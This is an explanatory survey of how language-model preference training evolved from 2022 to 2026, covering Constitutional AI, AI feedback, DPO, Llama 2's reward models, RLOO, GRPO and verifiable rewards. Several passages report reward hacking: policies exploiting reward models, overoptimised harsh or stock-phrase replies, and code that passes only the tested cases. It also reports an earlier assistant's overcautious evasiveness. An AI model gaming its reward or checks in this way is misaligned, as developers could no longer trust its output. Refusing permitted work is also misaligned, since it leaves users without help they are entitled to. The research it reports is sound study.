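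A good score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee a good policy. Its developers found that scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well, which makes sense because the benchmark also involves picking the best answer from a set. Scores predicted PPO results less reliably, because the match between the reward model and the policy also mattered there. During PPO, the policy writes new kinds of answers that a fixed test doesn't contain. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found in 2023 that reward models with similar test accuracy can differ greatly on such answers.

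A single accuracy figure also does not show what a reward model has learned. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer to judge one of six qualities, such as harmlessness, correctness or verbosity. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM, the classifier chose correctly between two options 91% of the time for coherence but only 55% for harmlessness. The paper reported that average results on its benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO.

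The classifier shows what information a reward model contains, but not whether the model's score depends on that information. Ordinary chat models did nearly as well. Llama 2 13B averaged 73.5% across the six qualities, compared with 74.4% for UltraRM, so much of the information was probably present before any training on comparisons.

A benchmark also has its own standard of what people should prefer. Movva and colleagues relabelled Chatbot Arena comparisons in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37% higher on RewardBench 2's safety questions, with no loss in overall performance. The original votes were wrong by the benchmark's standard, but many of the voters may have chosen the answer they wanted.

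## Replacements for labellers, reward models and PPO, December 2022 to 2026

The 2022 training procedure depended on human labellers, a separate reward model and PPO. Over the next few years, researchers found ways to do without each of them, starting with the labellers.

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic described an assistant trained without any human labels for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with 16 short written principles, called a constitution. The principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of comparisons, whose combined effect on a model nobody can determine by reading them. Developers can also change the goal by editing the text, without collecting new labels. Anthropic particularly wanted to correct the evasiveness that its earlier labels had taught the model.

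### Critique and revision

The procedure starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complies with harmful requests. The model answers a red-teaming prompt, criticises its answer using one principle, and rewrites it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model notes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and it then revises its answer to advise against hacking.

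The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers had 42,496 red-teaming prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a language model, which gave about 731,000 revisions. They added about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on both.

The first revision removed most of the harmful content. Anthropic's reward models scored later revisions as still more harmless but less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

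### Comparisons labelled by a model

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A second model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers did not ask it for a simple verdict. They took the probabilities it gave to options A and B and used them as the label. If the feedback model gives A the probability p, the reward model's loss is

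loss = −p ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when the score gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability given by the label. A label of 70% therefore trains the model towards a gap of 0.85, while a label of 100% pushes the scores apart without limit. Probability labels worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

The researchers also had a feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This improved its accuracy, but after the reasoning it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%. Training on such labels made the policy's answers more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results, and it kept the target gap between the two answers' reward scores to at most 0.41.

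The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in Anthropic's earlier work. Constitutional AI replaced only part of the human feedback. The model that wrote the first answers had also been trained to be helpful using human feedback.

### Harmlessness without evasion

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than policies trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It was also virtually never evasive, and usually explained its objection where the earlier assistant would have replied that it couldn't answer.

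The comparison did not test human and AI judgement on equal terms. Anthropic had told the workers in this test to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older human labels came from workers who had not received that instruction and who had chosen the more harmful reply at each turn. Labels from people given the new instruction might have produced an equally good policy. The result still shows that a model can apply a written standard well enough to train on, and that developers can correct a mistake in the standard cheaply.

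Too much training again caused overoptimisation, but in a new form. The policy became overly harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or reassured them with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help, but the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that AI feedback and human feedback performed comparably on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. AI feedback improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the labeller was the same model as the starting policy. Skipping the reward model and having a language model score each answer during training worked better still.

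However, similar agreement rates can hide a systematic difference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and people compare summaries from two trained models. People agreed with each other 65% of the time and with GPT-4 70% of the time. But people preferred the first model's summaries 58% of the time and GPT-4 only 47%, so GPT-4 would have picked the other model as the winner. GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the researchers told it to consider conciseness too, it preferred the first model's summaries 54% of the time.

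Adding more AI labels doesn't correct this kind of bias, because they all share it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work on combining many cheap AI labels with a few good human labels to recover what people prefer. AI feedback gives developers speed and a standard that outsiders can read, but they still need people to find where the labelling model's judgement differs from theirs.

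### The best policy under a KL penalty

The separate reward model was the next part to be challenged, and the challenge came from a formula. Written out in full, the best possible policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

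r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Reinforcement learning maximises the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Replacing r with the expression above turns this into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends only on the starting policy and the reward, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

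The table applies the formula to a prompt with three possible answers and β = 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | π₀ exp(r/β) | Best probability | β log(π*/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 1.478 | 80.1% | 0.69 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.300 | 16.3% | −0.31 |
| C | 50% | −1 | 0.068 | 3.7% | −1.31 |

The last column equals the reward minus β log Z, which is 0.31. So anyone who knew the two policies could work out the differences between the rewards without seeing the reward model.

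### Reading the optimum as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

On this view, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied as well as protecting against a faulty reward model. Without it, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect, so every user who asked for a poem would get the same one. Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse.

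Their interpretation also separates deciding which distribution of answers developers want from deciding how to approximate it. For example, if the only aim is to stop a chatbot from swearing, the target distribution can give probability zero to answers that contain a swear word and leave the others in their original proportions. If answer C in the table contained a swear word, A and B would rise from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%. Developers could approximate this target by training the policy, or by discarding any answer that contains a swear word and drawing another.

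Korbak and colleagues went further and argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. That conclusion is harder to defend, because real training often stops well short of the posterior, and the result then depends on the path training takes as well as on its target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their view did not yet explain the square-root pattern in Anthropic's 2022 results. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a further doubt, because in practice an explicit penalty often does little more than stopping early, as Gao and colleagues had found.

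### How DPO removes the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train a policy on comparisons directly. Rafailov and colleagues started from the expression for r above. Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If people preferred A to B, the loss is

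loss = −ln σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)])

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. The policy is its own reward model.

Suppose β = 0.1. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by β gives a score gap of 0.14, so the predicted preference for A is 53% and the loss is 0.63. A predicted preference of 73% requires a gap of 1, so training would have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

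Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is weighted by σ(gap in favour of the rejected answer), so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have more influence. In the example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Removing the weight can make the model's text degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy doesn't generate any answers during training, and there is no value function. This made the method much easier for academic groups and small companies to use.

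In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the only PPO model the researchers could find for Anthropic's comparisons was no better than a base model. They instead compared a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model, trained on the same data, with best-of-128 sampling, and the DPO model did as well or better.

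In another test, on film reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, this suggests that PPO did not reach it.

### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much PPO's results depend on tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems. PPO with small batches reduced this to 18.0%, while PPO with larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%.

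They then tested tuned PPO against DPO on Anthropic's comparison data, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 judged PPO's replies better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and rated 28% as ties. PPO's lead was smaller (36% to 28%) over an iterated version of DPO, in which the model generates new answers each round, a reward model labels them, and the model is trained on the result.

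The researchers also used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. For training, they chose the more helpful answer if both answers in a pair were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows results for the same Llama 2 model, scored by evaluation models that were not used in the training.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
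| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| With pairs of two unsafe answers removed | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| With pairs of two safe answers removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after further fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO did badly when its starting model wrote answers unlike those in the dataset, and fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers helped. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised safety but eliminated the gain in helpfulness, probably because these were the only pairs in which the label rewarded helpfulness. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

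DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO samples new answers from the policy, scores them, and applies the KL penalty to them. Xu and colleagues proved that, in theory, every policy PPO could converge on also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima, including policies that favour answers outside the dataset. The later work on overoptimisation under DPO found the same problem. Iteration reduces the problem by collecting comparisons on the policy's current answers, but it brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid.

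On hard programming contest problems, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none, while PPO solved 22.4% and the supervised model 15.2%. These are extreme results from one group that had worked hard on PPO, and success is easier to test reliably in code than in conversation. DPO has worked well at large scale elsewhere. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta said that DPO took less compute than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta still trained a reward model and used it to select the best of several answers for supervised fine-tuning.

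### Two reward models in Llama 2

Other developers kept the reward model and changed its design. For Llama 2's chat models, released in July 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model had difficulty doing both jobs well. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons to train the two models.

Labellers also marked how much better the preferred answer was. Anthropic had collected similar marks in 2022 but used them only to discard the weakest preferences. Meta added a margin m to the loss,

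loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

with a larger m for stronger preferences. An answer that labellers called significantly better therefore had to score further ahead than one they called slightly better.

During reinforcement learning, the safety model supplied the reward if the prompt was marked as potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness model supplied it. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness could not make up for a very low safety score, whereas Sparrow's formula allowed a reply's popularity to outweigh a probable rule violation.

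### Reward models that reason before they score

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a score or choosing an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. The written assessment is useful when the judgement takes several steps, such as checking a calculation. Constitutional AI's step-by-step labeller was an early example.

From 2024, researchers trained models specifically to judge answers. Google DeepMind's generative verifiers (2024) write out their reasoning about a solution, then give a probability that it is correct. DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025, writes its own criteria for each question, assesses the answers against them and gives each a mark out of ten. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched known preferences. Such models therefore still depend on the quality of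 the comparisons used to train them.

A generative reward model can also judge the same answers several times. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 84% of the time. In practice the errors are correlated, because the same model writes all five verdicts. When Bai and colleagues averaged five chains of reasoning in Constitutional AI, accuracy rose only slightly.

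The main drawback of generative reward models is that they are slow. During training, an ordinary reward model processes each answer once, while a generative one may have to generate hundreds of words about it. The written assessment can also be persuasive even when the verdict is wrong.

### RLOO and GRPO

PPO's value function is often as large as the policy, and developers have to train both at once. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere argued that fine-tuning doesn't need a value function. A language model that has had supervised training already writes reasonable answers, so its updates are much less erratic than those of an agent learning a game from scratch.

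Their method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), has the policy write several answers to each prompt. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others:

advantage = reward of this answer − average reward of the other answers

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Subtracting the average leaves the expected direction of training unchanged. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of the gradient of log π over the policy's own answers is zero, and multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the answer still gives zero. But the subtraction removes much of the noise. If one prompt's answers all score around 50 and another's around 2, only the differences within each prompt affect the update. In Cohere's tests, which included Anthropic's dialogue data, RLOO did better than PPO and DPO.

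GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares answers within a group. As Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

It keeps PPO's limit on how much a probability can usefully change in one round. The table shows both methods for a group of four answers.

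| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

The division puts all prompts on a similar scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If four answers score 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, GRPO gives the best one an advantage of 1.41, nearly as large as in the table. If the differences between those scores are only noise in the reward model's output, the policy is trained on that noise.

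Wu and colleagues estimate that dropping PPO's value function roughly halves the memory and compute. PPO uses four networks but trains only the policy and the value function, and training a network takes far more memory than running it. In exchange, the policy has to write several answers to every prompt, and every token in an answer receives the same credit, so a good opening and a mistaken last sentence are rewarded or penalised together.

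### Rewards checked by program

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one combines easily with GRPO. If two of eight answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

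Fatigue, flattery and answer length don't affect the scores a program gives. The policy can train against a program for much longer than against a reward model, because an answer that only looks right gets no reward. The policy can still exploit gaps in the check, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the tests. A check of the final answer also can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right result.

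Most conversational requests have no comparable result that a program can check. A program can confirm that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words, but not that it is kind. An explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old has no single correct wording, and its success depends on the child. For such requests, the reward has to come from people's judgements or from a model that imitates or replaces them. Rubric rewards divide the judgement into smaller questions, but a language model usually has to answer them.

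### What assistants are trained with now

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 show that much of the 2022 procedure survives. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it fine-tunes models on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Anthropic listed both human feedback and Constitutional AI among its training methods in its 2025 report on Claude 4. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons for its principles, and said that Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers.

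Chinese developers have published more detail. The 2025 report on Alibaba's Qwen3 describes rewards from fixed rules, from a language model that compares answers with a reference, and, for questions with no reference answer, from a reward model trained on human preferences. That reward model does much the same job as InstructGPT's did in 2022, but for only some prompts.

PPO is no longer the default. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, and Qwen3's developers used it to train their model on reasoning problems. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name their algorithms in these accounts, so outsiders can't tell how far the largest American assistants have moved away from PPO. The textbook description has changed less. An October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presented supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard process, with DPO as an alternative.

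DeepSeek's report on R1 also shows how developers now use different rewards for different tasks. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with rewards from automated checks, and used reward models to make it helpful and harmless in general conversation. A language model, not human labellers, supplied the comparisons for the helpfulness reward model. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that training against them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.
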